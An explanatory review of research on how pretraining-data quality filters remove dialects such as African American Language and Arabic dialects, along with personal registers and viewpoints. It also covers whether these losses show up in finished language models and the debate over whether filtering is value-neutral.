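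The word list did some of what its designers intended: the annotators judged a smaller share of the AAL texts to be inappropriate or stereotypical in the filtered version than in the version without the list. But even in the filtered version, they considered 28.9 per cent of the AAL texts inappropriate for a language model to write and 24.5 per cent stereotypical. Both figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed about individual texts.

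In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared this type of filter with others. They measured how many mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, each of seven filters removed from samples of English Common Crawl pages. C4's word list removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men. Among Western women, the harm filters removed mentions of pornographic actors most often. Toxicity classifiers removed less than 1 per cent of mentions in every group, again usually a larger share for women than for men.

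Unlike the harm filters, the quality filters removed a larger share of mentions of Western men than of Western women. A classifier based on Wikipedia removed 12.7 per cent of mentions of Western women and 15.1 per cent of mentions of Western men. With Reddit-linked pages as the reference set, the figures were 33.1 and 44.6 per cent. Findings about harm filters therefore cannot be assumed to apply to quality filters. These figures also describe the people a page mentions, who may have nothing in common with its writer. Before any of the seven filters ran, 79 per cent of the mentions were already of men.

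### Dialects that the web seldom contains

AAL is also scarce before quality filtering. Even in RedPajama-v2, the detector flagged fewer than two documents in 1,000. If at most 45 per cent of those contain AAL, as in C4, the true rate is below one in 1,000. RedPajama-v2 had already passed through language identification, which may have removed some AAL, but the corpus would still contain very little of it if every later filter were dropped.

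Deas and colleagues compared how the filters scored AAL from three sources: transcripts of conversations, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest. The transcripts are close to everyday AAL speech, and many filters would apparently keep them more readily than the AAL that is common online. But linguists recorded these conversations for research, and few such transcripts are on the web. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect the amount of AAL in a corpus more than the choice of filter does.

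The only results in the three audits that bear on Indian, Nigerian and Singapore English are *AboutMe*'s figures by region. The Gopher rules removed 30 per cent of pages associated with Southern Asia, which includes India, and 26 per cent of those associated with Northern Europe. This comparison cannot show how filters treat Indian English, because a page from India may be written in an international style of English and may differ from a Northern European page in subject or layout.

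Arabic provides clearer evidence of a gap between the web and everyday language. Newspapers, schools and official documents use Modern Standard Arabic, but people in Egypt, Morocco or the Gulf speak dialects that differ from it and from one another. *AraT5* (2021), a paper on Arabic language models, examined one million paragraphs from the Arabic part of mC4, the multilingual version of C4. A classifier labelled 99.83 per cent of them as Modern Standard Arabic. Most of the rest were advertisements or names of soap operas, with some short dialect passages from web forums. In the Twitter posts collected for the models, 28.39 per cent of the content was dialectal.

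mC4 contains only pages that a language identifier had accepted as Arabic, so this step could have removed some dialect. The contrast with Twitter suggests a larger cause, which is that people write dialect mainly in places that web crawls capture poorly. A quality filter cannot keep text that was never in the pool.

Some developers of Arabic models also exclude dialect on purpose. The *AQL-Lite* (2026) pipeline selects Modern Standard Arabic in a separate stage, called "dialect control", before a model scores the pages for quality. Other developers judge their filters by benchmark scores, without explicitly selecting by dialect. AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, adapted FineWeb's rules and FineWeb-Edu's educational ratings to Arabic. They chose the educational filter because it gave the best average on ten tests, 34.7 per cent compared with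 34.0 without it. The gain is small, and the average does not show how the filter affected the dialects in the pool.

*AraMUS* (2023), which introduced another Arabic model, filtered 8.7 terabytes of Common Crawl text down to 439 gigabytes, a cut of 95 per cent. It then added 47 gigabytes of dialect text from its own separate collection to make the model more familiar with the way people speak.

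## Which registers and viewpoints are removed

Besides removing dialects, a quality filter can favour certain forms of writing, subjects or opinions. For example, a bus passenger's diary and a think tank's report that both argue for lower fares share a subject and an opinion but differ in form. A second think tank report that argues for higher fares differs from the first only in opinion. Researchers have shown that filters change the mix of forms and subjects in a corpus. The evidence on opinions is indirect, because no study appears to have measured them in the same pool of web pages before and after quality filtering.

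### Student opinion pieces and exam essays

To test form and subject together, Gururangan and colleagues used their replica of GPT-3's filter to score 10,000 opinion pieces from their collection of school newspapers. A program grouped the vocabulary of the pieces into ten topics. A regression then estimated how much each topic, the use of pronouns and the length of a piece changed its score, with the other features held constant. The table shows each topic's effect relative to a piece entirely about food.

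| Feature of the piece | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| About Trump, the presidency and elections | +35 |
| About sport | +25 |
| About people, women and the media | +20 |
| About music | +11 |
| About films | +6 |
| About Christmas and holidays | −6 |
| Contains a first- or second-person pronoun | −5 |
| Twice as long | +9 |

Using "I" or "you" lowers a piece's score by about 5 points, while writing about the election rather than food raises it by about 35. The pronoun effect probably understates how much the filter penalises personal writing, because chatty pieces also differ from formal ones in vocabulary and sentence structure, which the regression leaves out. The texts were also all student opinion pieces, so they varied much less in form than web pages do.

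In the wider collection, an interview with a graduating student, who advised younger pupils to drink coffee and hand in their work, scored 0.001, while a report on Nike's advertising campaign with the American football player Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99. Under GPT-3's random rule, the interview has a 0.2 per cent chance of being kept and the report a 91 per cent chance.

Exam essays show the effect of subject more clearly because all the writers are doing the same task. Gururangan and colleagues used the filter to score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Each essay responds to one of eight statements. Essays on whether most advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while those on whether it is best to travel in a group with a guide averaged 0.05. The filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' grades (0.12), so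 a well-written essay about travel would usually score far below a poor one about advertising.

Gururangan and colleagues point out that the travel question tends to draw out personal experiences, so a question's subject can affect the form of the answers. But personal stories are probably not the whole explanation, because the lowest average, 0.04, was for a statement about whether students should learn ideas or facts.

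Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested the effect of style more directly with their rewrites, which put a page into Wikipedia style but keep its facts. The rewriting changed the FineWeb-Edu filter's decision from remove to keep for about 7 per cent of the documents. Style alone can therefore decide whether a page is kept, although it did not for most pages in this test.

### Literary prizes and reliable news

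The GPT-3 filter's scores also conflict with other standards of good writing. Gururangan and colleagues used the filter to score books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. The poetry and plays scored lower than the non-fiction, the novels and even amateur fan fiction, although some of the prize-winning books came from Books3, the collection that supplied the book part of the filter's reference set.

The researchers then compared the filter's scores for 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record of factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no significant difference. One article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93, which gives it a 54 per cent chance of being kept. This is unsurprising because the filter counts words and pairs of words and cannot check a claim. An invented story written like a news report contains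 many of the same words as a true one.

Selecting text that resembles a reference set also does not keep out harmful text. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests, the filter based on Reddit-linked pages kept 55 per cent of all sentences but 69 per cent of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers flagged as harmful.

The disagreement over poetry does not prove that the filter is wrong. A developer could reply that the filter was not designed to judge literary merit. Gururangan and colleagues also accept that the other standards of quality have biases of their own, and note that 84 per cent of Pulitzer Prizes from 1918 to 2016 went to white authors. The news result is stronger evidence against the filter, because almost any definition of high-quality text for a model that answers factual questions would include accuracy.

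### Training a separate model on each register

Losing a register matters less if it is useless for training. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) tested how useful each register is by training models on one at a time. The researchers used a version of HPLT v2, a large web collection, whose makers had removed duplicates but not low-quality pages, because further cleaning might have removed more of some registers than of others. A classifier had labelled each page with one or more of nine main registers, or with none. For each register, the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, following Hugging Face's recipe for testing FineWeb. They also trained models on two narrower registers and on pages labelled as both instructions and information.

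All but one of these models had a lower average on nine benchmarks than a model trained on a random sample of the whole collection. The exception was trained on pages that combined instructions with information. Among the rest, the models trained on how-to pages, descriptions of things and people, and opinion writing scored highest. Those trained on song lyrics and poems, machine-translated pages, and advertising scored lowest. The model trained on news scored surprisingly low, given that much of GPT-3's reference set was professional news writing.

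The next table shows large differences between benchmarks that are not visible in the averages. CommonsenseQA, which the earlier comparisons did not use, tests everyday knowledge.

| Register | Typical texts | Where its model did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| How-to | Recipes, instructions | PIQA, HellaSwag |
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | MMLU, ARC |
| Narrative | News, blogs | Social IQA, WinoGrande |
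| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | WinoGrande, Social IQA, CommonsenseQA |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | CommonsenseQA |

The narrative model barely beat guessing on the harder ARC questions, and the how-to model was among the worst on MMLU. A developer who chose pages by their effect on MMLU would therefore discard recipes, but one who used PIQA would keep them.

Myntti and colleagues then trained models on equal mixtures of registers. A model trained on how-to pages, descriptions, pages that combine instructions with information, and opinion writing had a higher average benchmark score than one trained on FineWeb. The average was much lower without the opinion writing. Opinion pieces often use "I" and "you", which lower a page's score under GPT-3's filter, so the filter may penalise writing that would improve benchmark results.

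Adding narrative to the best mixture lowered the average benchmark score slightly, while adding forum discussions and then spoken language lowered it more. These registers may not be harmful in themselves. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so going from four parts to six reduced each part from 25 billion tokens to about 17 billion, and the score could have dropped because the models saw less of the better text. The researchers trained one small model on each dataset, so small differences may be due to chance. They also point out that none of the nine benchmarks tests poetry writing, which a model trained on lyrics and poetry might be expected to do well.

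### Which kinds of page two current filters keep

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) examined what the quality filters behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM discard, which Myntti and colleagues did not. It started with a corpus of 200 billion tokens that had already been deduplicated and filtered by fixed rules. It sorted the pages into 24 topics, such as health or politics, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or comment sections. The formats roughly correspond to registers. It then took the 29 billion tokens that each filter scored highest and compared their mix of topics and formats with that of the original corpus.

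The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters both increased the share of pages about politics, health, history, and science and technology. Both also favoured explanatory articles, tutorials, academic writing, and question-and-answer forums. FineWeb-Edu's filter changed the mix of topics more. DCLM's filter kept far more pages about entertainment and games, and more comment sections and creative writing. These differences fit how the filters were designed, since DCLM's reference set includes posts from a Reddit forum, while FineWeb-Edu's instructions give higher scores to pages that resemble a textbook.

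Myntti and colleagues found that explanations and instructions helped their models while forum discussions did not, which suggests a practical reason for part of this selection. But the filters favour forums where people answer questions. A filter can remove arguments and small talk between forum users even as the share of pages from forums goes up.

Wettig and colleagues also measured how much of each filter's benefit comes from changing the mix of topics and formats. They copied each filter's proportions but picked pages at random within each category. For FineWeb-Edu, this achieved 84 per cent of the filter's average gain on nine benchmarks, compared with 35 per cent for DCLM. FineWeb-Edu's gain therefore comes largely from using more of certain kinds of page. A random explanatory page about science may help with these tests almost as much as one selected by the filter, which makes it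 harder to describe the filter as a detector of good writing.

Educational filters that use the same scale can also differ in which subjects they remove. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, applied FineWeb-Edu's five-point scale to Romanian pages, with ratings from Google's Gemma 3 instead of Llama 3. Pages about food, such as recipes and restaurant reviews, made up a similar share of the Romanian and English text before filtering, but the Romanian filter increased that share while the English filter reduced it. The study does not establish whether the rating model or a difference between Romanian and English food pages caused this.

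Filters sometimes remove text on subjects that developers want. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that DCLM's filter kept too little web text related to programming. Models trained on its selection did worse on code than models trained on pages chosen for their variety.

### Political positions in filtered corpora

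The closest evidence on opinion comes from comparisons of finished corpora. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled between 175,000 and 474,000 documents from each of four corpora and used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither. The four include Dolma 3, the main pretraining corpus of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 model, and Dolmino 3, a smaller, more strictly filtered corpus used for the last tenth of the model's training.

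| Corpus | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |

All four corpora contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text, and the two more heavily curated ones, Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3, are somewhat more balanced. The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning text may be higher, because in a test on news articles the labelling method identified 59 per cent of left-leaning articles and 75 per cent of right-leaning ones.

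Ceron and colleagues also measured positions on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. For each issue, they calculated

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

A value of 1 means every document that takes a position supports the policy, and −1 means every such document opposes it. On each issue, all four corpora leaned the same way, and the average correlation between their stances was 0.96. Some corpora leaned more strongly than others on certain issues, notably foreign policy and free markets. Ceron and colleagues conclude that filtering and curation have only a limited effect on a corpus's overall political content.

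The comparison doesn't fully support this conclusion. The four corpora differ in their sources as well as their filters, and none is an unfiltered version of another. A different choice of sources could therefore offset a filter's effect on the balance of opinion. The similarity between the corpora does make it unlikely that heavier curation reverses the political lean of web text, but it doesn't rule out a moderate shift or the loss of positions that few people hold.

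*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 political topics in C4 and found strong progressive leanings on social questions such as abortion and gay rights, and a fairly even balance on economic ones. It has a similar limitation to the first study, because without the same measurements on the pages that Google discarded, nobody can tell whether the filters caused this pattern or the web already had it.

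Some filters may affect political balance. GPT-3's filter favoured pages resembling those that Reddit users had shared, and Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 43 per cent of Reddit users called themselves liberal and 19 per cent conservative. In their study, school newspapers from more Republican counties also scored lower. But a county's votes do not show what its students wrote, and a classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages could learn the style of popular journalism without learning its politics.

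Evidence on cultural perspectives is even weaker. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared mentions of Western people with mentions of people they class as post-colonial, a group that includes African Americans and other minorities in Western countries. Neither the Wikipedia-based filter nor the filter based on Reddit-linked pages consistently removed more mentions of one group than the other. The Wikipedia-based filter removed 17.2 per cent of mentions of post-colonial men, about two points more than for Western men, but 11.2 per cent of mentions of post-colonial women, 1.5 points less than for Western women. Mentions are also weak evidence of perspective, since a London newspaper's profile of a Kenyan politician counts as a mention of a post-colonial person even if it presents an entirely British view of Kenya.

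### Why topic and register are weak stand-ins for opinion

A filter can remove a register without removing any political position. If diarists and columnists hold the same range of views on bus fares, a corpus with the columns and without the diaries still contains every view. But it loses diarists' accounts of waiting for a bus they cannot afford, which are part of viewpoint diversity if the term also covers experiences and social positions.

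A filter can also keep every topic while narrowing the range of people who write about it. Both filters in Wettig and colleagues' study increased the share of health pages, but the extra pages could come mainly from hospitals and medical publishers, while patients' descriptions of the same illnesses disappear. The increase in political pages could likewise consist mostly of explanations of how parliaments work, with very few arguments about what they should do.

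Counting topics and formats can miss much of what a quality filter changes. Wettig and colleagues measured their models' perplexity on text held out from training. It was 12.1 for the model trained on a random sample of the corpus and 14.7 for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection. A random selection of pages with the same mix of topics and formats as FineWeb-Edu's raised perplexity only to 12.9. For DCLM, the filter's selection raised it to 14.0 and the copied mix to 12.5. By this measure, most of the change happens within the categories, for example when one page about health replaces another in the same format. The experiment does not show whether the replaced pages differed from their replacements in style, accuracy or opinion.

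Even a direct count of political positions can miss a loss of viewpoints. Suppose a pool has 600 pages in favour of higher welfare payments and 400 against, which gives a stance of 0.2. Half the pages on each side are by people who have lived on welfare. If a filter removes only those pages, 300 in favour and 200 against remain. The stance is still 0.2, but the corpus no longer has any pages by people with first-hand experience of welfare.

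To measure the effect on opinion, researchers would have to label the positions and the writers' backgrounds in one pool of pages, filter it, and compare the pages kept with those removed. The exam essays allow a smaller test. Their writers argued for or against the same statements in the same register, so neither the question nor the type of writing could explain a difference in score between the two sides. Researchers could also adapt Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's method by rewriting a page to argue the opposite case in the same style and checking whether the filter's decision changes.

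## Whether the loss shows in the finished models

Quality filters remove most AAL and many personal pages, but this affects users only if it makes the model worse at predicting AAL and that weakness carries over into the finished model's answers. Experiments support the first step fairly well, though mostly indirectly. The second is hard to trace to filtering, because training after pretraining also changes how a model handles dialect and how much its answers vary.

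### Models trained with and without a filter

A controlled test needs models that differ only in whether a filter selected their training text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) describes such a test, using models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on C4. The quality filter came from Google's PaLM model and favours pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The researchers trained each model further to answer questions and tested it on question sets from seven areas. The table shows the percentage change in some scores from those of the model trained on all of C4.

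| Text kept | Books | Biomedicine | Common sense | Average of all areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring 91% | −2.2 | +6.1 | +4.7 | +2.5 |
| Best-scoring 84% | −4.0 | +3.7 | +3.2 | +1.0 |
| Best-scoring 73% | −3.5 | +1.8 | +1.9 | +1.2 |
| Best-scoring 46% | −6.7 | +1.7 | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| Worst-scoring 73% | +2.1 | −2.2 | +1.2 | −3.1 |

The filter raised most scores but lowered those on questions about books at every setting, even though it rates books among the best text. So knowing what a filter removes isn't enough to predict where the model will do worse. None of the seven areas tested covers dialect or personal writing. The researchers trained only one model per setting, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

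Another experiment removed whole sources from the Pile. Leaving out its social text, about 1 per cent of the data, lowered common-sense scores by 3.5 per cent and raised scores on academic subjects by the same amount, while the average hardly changed.

*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a test that does include dialect. It measures perplexity on 546 kinds of English text and code, including two sets of tweets that researchers had sorted in an earlier study into African American-aligned and white-aligned English, using location and census data. Magnusson and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion parameters, each on about 150 billion tokens from a different corpus. The three trained only on Common Crawl text did badly, and erratically, on some kinds of text. The one trained on C4 had a perplexity of 391,171 on one collection of scientific papers and 14 on an overlapping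 collection that other developers had prepared differently.

Magnusson and colleagues suggest that a single set of cleaning rules may have removed some kinds of text completely. But the worst results were on typesetting commands and programming languages, not dialect. Their main comparison averages the two sets of tweets, so it cannot show whether any corpus widened the gap between them. The six corpora differ in their sources as well as their filters.

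The closest available experiment on dialect used a toxicity filter instead of a quality filter. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), DeepMind researchers trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, with and without the pages that a classifier had scored as possibly toxic. The strictest filter raised the loss by 7 per cent on the least toxic documents and by 34 per cent on the most toxic ones, so the model became much worse at predicting the kind of text the filter had removed. Even the unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on AAL tweets and 4.77 on white-aligned ones, which convert to perplexities of about 252 and 118, and filtering widened this gap. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports the same pattern for other ways of making models less toxic, and attributes it to biased examples in the data used to train toxicity classifiers.

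A quality filter that removes as much AAL as FineWeb-Edu's does probably has a similar effect, since Wettig and colleagues found that the FineWeb-Edu filter made a model worse at predicting ordinary web pages. The size of the effect on AAL is unknown. AAL shares most of its words and much of its grammar with other varieties of English, so a model can still learn those from the remaining pages.

Average loss is also an incomplete measure of harm. Magnusson and colleagues found that 5 per cent of the items in a model's vocabulary accounted for about half of the total loss. A model could therefore predict the common words in a tweet well and still misread its grammar.

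The DeepMind paper adds a mathematical reason for caution, using a filter that blocks some of a model's outputs. Suppose the filter lets every text through with a chance of at least ε. For a text of n tokens, the loss per token then rises by at most

−ln(ε) / n

If the filter blocked 99 of every 100 AAL texts that the model wrote, ε would be 0.01. AAL would almost disappear from the output, but the loss on an AAL text of 100 tokens would rise by at most 0.046, which is tiny compared with 5.53. The bound does not apply directly to filters on training text, but the researchers warn that a small difference in loss can hide a large bias there too.

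### Dialect gaps in recent models

Newer and larger models still handle AAL and mainstream English differently. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on AAL tweets and on mainstream versions written by a language model. Given the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room" as the better continuation. The researchers also asked the models whether each text was positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, they gave different answers for the two versions of a tweet in 15 to 53 per cent of pairs.

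Poor translation could produce such differences. To check, the researchers translated the mainstream versions back into AAL and looked only at tweets that received the same label before and after this round trip. They also required native speakers to have judged the back-translation natural. They then calculated

Pr(AAL label = mainstream label | AAL label = back-translated AAL label)

For Google's Gemma 3, agreement between the dialects was 84.9 per cent on all pairs and 86.6 per cent on this stricter measure, so translation errors explain little of that model's inconsistency. A company that sorts complaints with such a model could miss an angry message because its writer used AAL.

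Choosing "I'm going to" over "Imma" is less clearly a mistake, because AAL speakers use both. A fairer standard is how often speakers use features of the dialect. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, compared models with speakers using 100 excerpts from recorded interviews. They gave each model five turns of conversation and a summary of what came next, without mentioning dialect, and had it write the next turn 50 times. At least one of five grammatical features of AAL appeared in 5.0 to 7.5 per cent of the models' turns, compared with 14 per cent of the real ones.

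With only 100 real turns, the speakers' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 22 per cent. The classifier that counted the features was also trained on the same collection of interviews, which may have helped it find those features in the real turns. The models probably use less AAL than the speakers, but the gap could be smaller than it looks.

Lack of knowledge cannot fully explain the gap. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the five features with an F1 score of up to 0.91 when it reasoned before answering, compared with up to 0.69 when it did not. Yet the reasoning version wrote the least AAL of the three models tested. All three were smaller, cheaper models released in 2025, so the best current models may do better on both tasks.

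De Timmerman and colleagues also cite a study that found models were less accurate on reasoning problems after AAL speakers reworded them in their own dialect. Accuracy fell considerably more than when researchers added AAL features by rule. This drop is more direct evidence of worse service than a preference between two phrases is. But none of these studies compares models trained on differently filtered text, so none shows how much of the gap comes from filtering.

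If a shortage of dialect text causes the gap, adding some should help. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining three models on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English, including Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican English. On sentiment questions in British, Indian and Australian English, Qwen3's score rose from 86.1 to 89.9, Llama 3.1's hardly changed, and Gemma 3's fell from 85.2 to 82.2. All three models did worse on language tests reworded in AAL, but they also did worse on the original versions, so the extra training seems to have damaged general abilities. The experiment is therefore a weak guide to what would happen if developers kept more dialect text from the start.

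### Later training as a rival cause

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then use preference training to adjust it towards the answers that people or other models rate highest. Many add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well, for example by passing a program's check for correctness. Each stage could make the model's writing more uniform, whatever text was used in pretraining.

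Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after every stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the variety in the model's answers before post-training.

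| Version of the model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips the first two stages | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Later training therefore removed about two thirds of the variety in the two main versions. In both, most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training, especially in the Think version, which learned from the answers of only two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some variety when it trained on examples from more sources. The variety of the example answers may therefore matter more than people's preferences.

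Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 38 per cent of the loss remained on a test of basic programming and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions. The Think and Instruct models' stories were much more alike than the original model's, but a language model acting as judge preferred them in more than 97 per cent of comparisons.

These results make later training the best-supported explanation for why a model's answers to the same prompt resemble each other. They do not show that filtering is harmless, because every version started from the same pretrained model, which had learned from filtered text and so lacked any variety the filters had removed. The measure also covers only meaning, not dialect or social position. Sixteen stories about different events would count as varied even if they all used mainstream English and had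 middle-class narrators.

Preference training can also affect dialect directly. It often uses a reward model, which learns from people's choices to predict which of two answers they would prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on a standard set of questions and answers, and on a version they had converted into AAL with fixed rules. On average, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in AAL. In one case, a model favoured refusing to reveal a partner's phone PIN when the question was in mainstream English, but favoured revealing it when the question was in AAL.

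All 17 reward models also gave higher average scores to the mainstream versions than to the converted ones. But on pairs of texts written by people, six scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAL higher, and two showed no significant difference. The converted text may have scored badly partly because it was unnatural. In an earlier study, AAL-speaking students rated the output of the spelling rules only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The test on human-written text was also flawed, because the reward models were given each text without a question. The evidence that reward models are less accurate on converted AAL is therefore stronger than the evidence that they generally score the dialect lower.

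Other experiments suggest that the early and late stages affect different abilities. Painter and colleagues found that continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning largely determined their models' scores on dialect tests. Preference training and reinforcement learning barely changed those scores but visibly changed how the models wrote. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that adding a fixed adjustment to the six models' internal activity, without any new training, made them favour AAL continuations more after AAL text. The models must therefore have learned something about AAL that they did not normally use.

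Later training may not be able to fill every gap left by pretraining. Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on web text from different years, then fine-tuned them on examples from the same period as the test. The models still scored about 0.4 points lower for each year between their pretraining text and the test. The effects of a shortage of dialect text could persist in the same way, although the researchers did not test that.

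### Understanding a dialect and writing in it

A chatbot that writes less AAL does not necessarily serve AAL speakers worse. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) asked students who regularly use the dialect to rate scripted conversations with chatbots. Three language models had rewritten the chatbots' lines with a low, medium or high amount of AAL. The twelve students who rated the written conversations gave the mainstream version the best scores on every quality, including trustworthiness and suitability for the chatbot's role, and their ratings generally fell as the amount of AAL rose.

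Deas and colleagues cite this study too broadly, as evidence that African American users prefer chatbots that write mainstream English. In the spoken version of the test, eight students preferred a chatbot with an African American voice, and the best-rated combination used that voice with mainstream grammar. All the raters came from one university and judged conversations they had not taken part in.

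The students were also judging a machine's imitation of AAL. The versions with the most AAL relied heavily on altered spellings, and some raters said that most of the models sounded like a young man, although the researchers had asked for a middle-aged woman. The students may have disliked the poor imitation more than the idea of a chatbot using their dialect. De Timmerman and colleagues cite another study in which AI writing tools alienated African American users both when the tools failed to recognise AAL and when they tried to imitate it.

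Users' needs depend on the task. A medical chatbot should correctly interpret "he been sick", which in AAL can mean that he has been sick for a long time, but it can reply in mainstream English. A tool that edits letters must be able to leave the writer's AAL as it is. A novelist might want a model to write convincing AAL dialogue. All three tasks require a model that handles the dialect well, so keeping good examples of AAL in the training text can be worthwhile even if most users want replies in mainstream English.

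### An experiment that could separate the causes

To measure the effect of filtering itself, researchers could train one model on a quality-filtered corpus and another on a random sample of the same pool, with equal amounts of text and the same settings. They would then test both on AAL and on mainstream versions with the same content. If L_F is the loss of the model trained on filtered text and L_U the loss of the other, the extra harm to AAL is

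G = [L_F(AAL) − L_U(AAL)] − [L_F(mainstream) − L_U(mainstream)]

Suppose filtering raises the loss by 0.30 on AAL and by 0.10 on the mainstream versions. Then G is 0.20, the part of the increase specific to AAL. A third model could train on randomly chosen pages with the same mix of topics and formats as the filtered corpus. If it did just as badly on AAL as the filtered model, the likely cause would be having fewer pages on subjects such as music and entertainment, rather than the filter's treatment of dialect within each subject.

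The tests would also need questions that depend on grammar, such as whether "she be working" means she is at work now. AAL speakers should write and check these questions. The same design would work for diaries and forum posts. Because the best retention rate rises with compute, the researchers would have to repeat the comparison with models of several sizes.

Researchers could then give all the models identical later training and test, before and after it, how well the models understand AAL and how varied their writing is. If the models differed before this training but not after, it would have hidden or repaired the filter's effect. If the difference remained, filtering would be a cause of the gap that users experience.

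A first test would not require new pretraining. Hugging Face has already trained matching models on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, and researchers with access to both could run them on interview transcripts and personal writing. A difference between the results would be informative, but finding none would prove little about African American Language (AAL), because FineWeb contains so little of it that both models may handle it equally badly.

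## Whether quality filtering is a neutral choice

Nobody has measured how much quality filtering harms the people whose writing it removes. Much of the dispute is therefore about principle. Defenders treat filtering as routine preparation, like deleting corrupted files. Critics reply that any choice of which text to remove reflects somebody's values.

### Three claims in one dispute

Critics make three claims that are easy to confuse: that developers cannot avoid selecting text, that every selection rule depends on a value judgment, and that a particular rule is unfair.

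Selection is unavoidable for practical reasons. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, nobody can collect a uniform random sample of everything people say or write. Mohri and colleagues found that an unfiltered pool worked best for their larger models, but even that pool depended on Common Crawl's choice of pages, which leaves out private letters and most conversation.

The claim that quality filtering involves value judgments requires a conceptual argument that nobody can rank pages without deciding what they are for. It doesn't depend on any group losing more of its pages than others, because a filter that removed the same share of every group's pages could still reflect a preference for science over sport.

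To show that a rule is unfair, critics must measure who loses and by how much, and they need a moral standard for judging the loss. Audits of school newspapers, personal websites and African American Language (AAL) provide some of the measurements but cannot provide the standard.

Confusing these claims makes both sides look stronger than they are. When defenders of filtering say that some selection is inevitable, they have not answered evidence that a particular filter is unfair. Critics can also show that a filter depends on values without showing that those values are bad.

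### The case for neutrality

Developers can choose a filter by its test results, whether or not they like the text it keeps. The BETR paper, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, reports results for web pages selected by their similarity to various sources. Models trained on pages resembling English Wikipedia averaged 55.9 per cent on ten tests, no better than the 56.0 for unfiltered text. Pages resembling the code site GitHub gave 52.3, and pages resembling a collection of mathematics problems gave 60.4. A developer who followed these results would reject the Wikipedia filter, even if they admired encyclopedias.

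Much of what filters remove is also junk by anyone's standard. Deleting a blank page, for example, removes no community's dialect or opinions. Nait Saada and colleagues consider removing junk the main value of filtering. They add that the reference set only guides the selection, while the large web corpus provides the diversity that a small set lacks.

Defenders can add that general ability serves everyone. People who write in AAL also ask about medicines and tax forms, so a model that knows more about these subjects should be more useful to them too. The BETR experiments give this some support by showing that text chosen for a wide range of tasks can also help with others. Once the researchers were selecting pages for more than about five benchmarks, adding another tended to raise scores on ten tests they had not targeted.

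Finally, developers can change how a model writes through training after pretraining, and some models can identify features of AAL that they seldom use. If models get their knowledge from pretraining and their style from later training, pretraining on a corpus of textbooks might do little harm.

Some engineers hope to go further and measure quality itself. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), which describes a filter that uses a language model to judge individual lines, says that an ideal filter would focus on "actual text quality" instead of proxies such as line length. The paper also accepts that there is no universal standard for high-quality data, so even an ideal filter would have no definite property to measure neutrally.

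### The case that every filter depends on values

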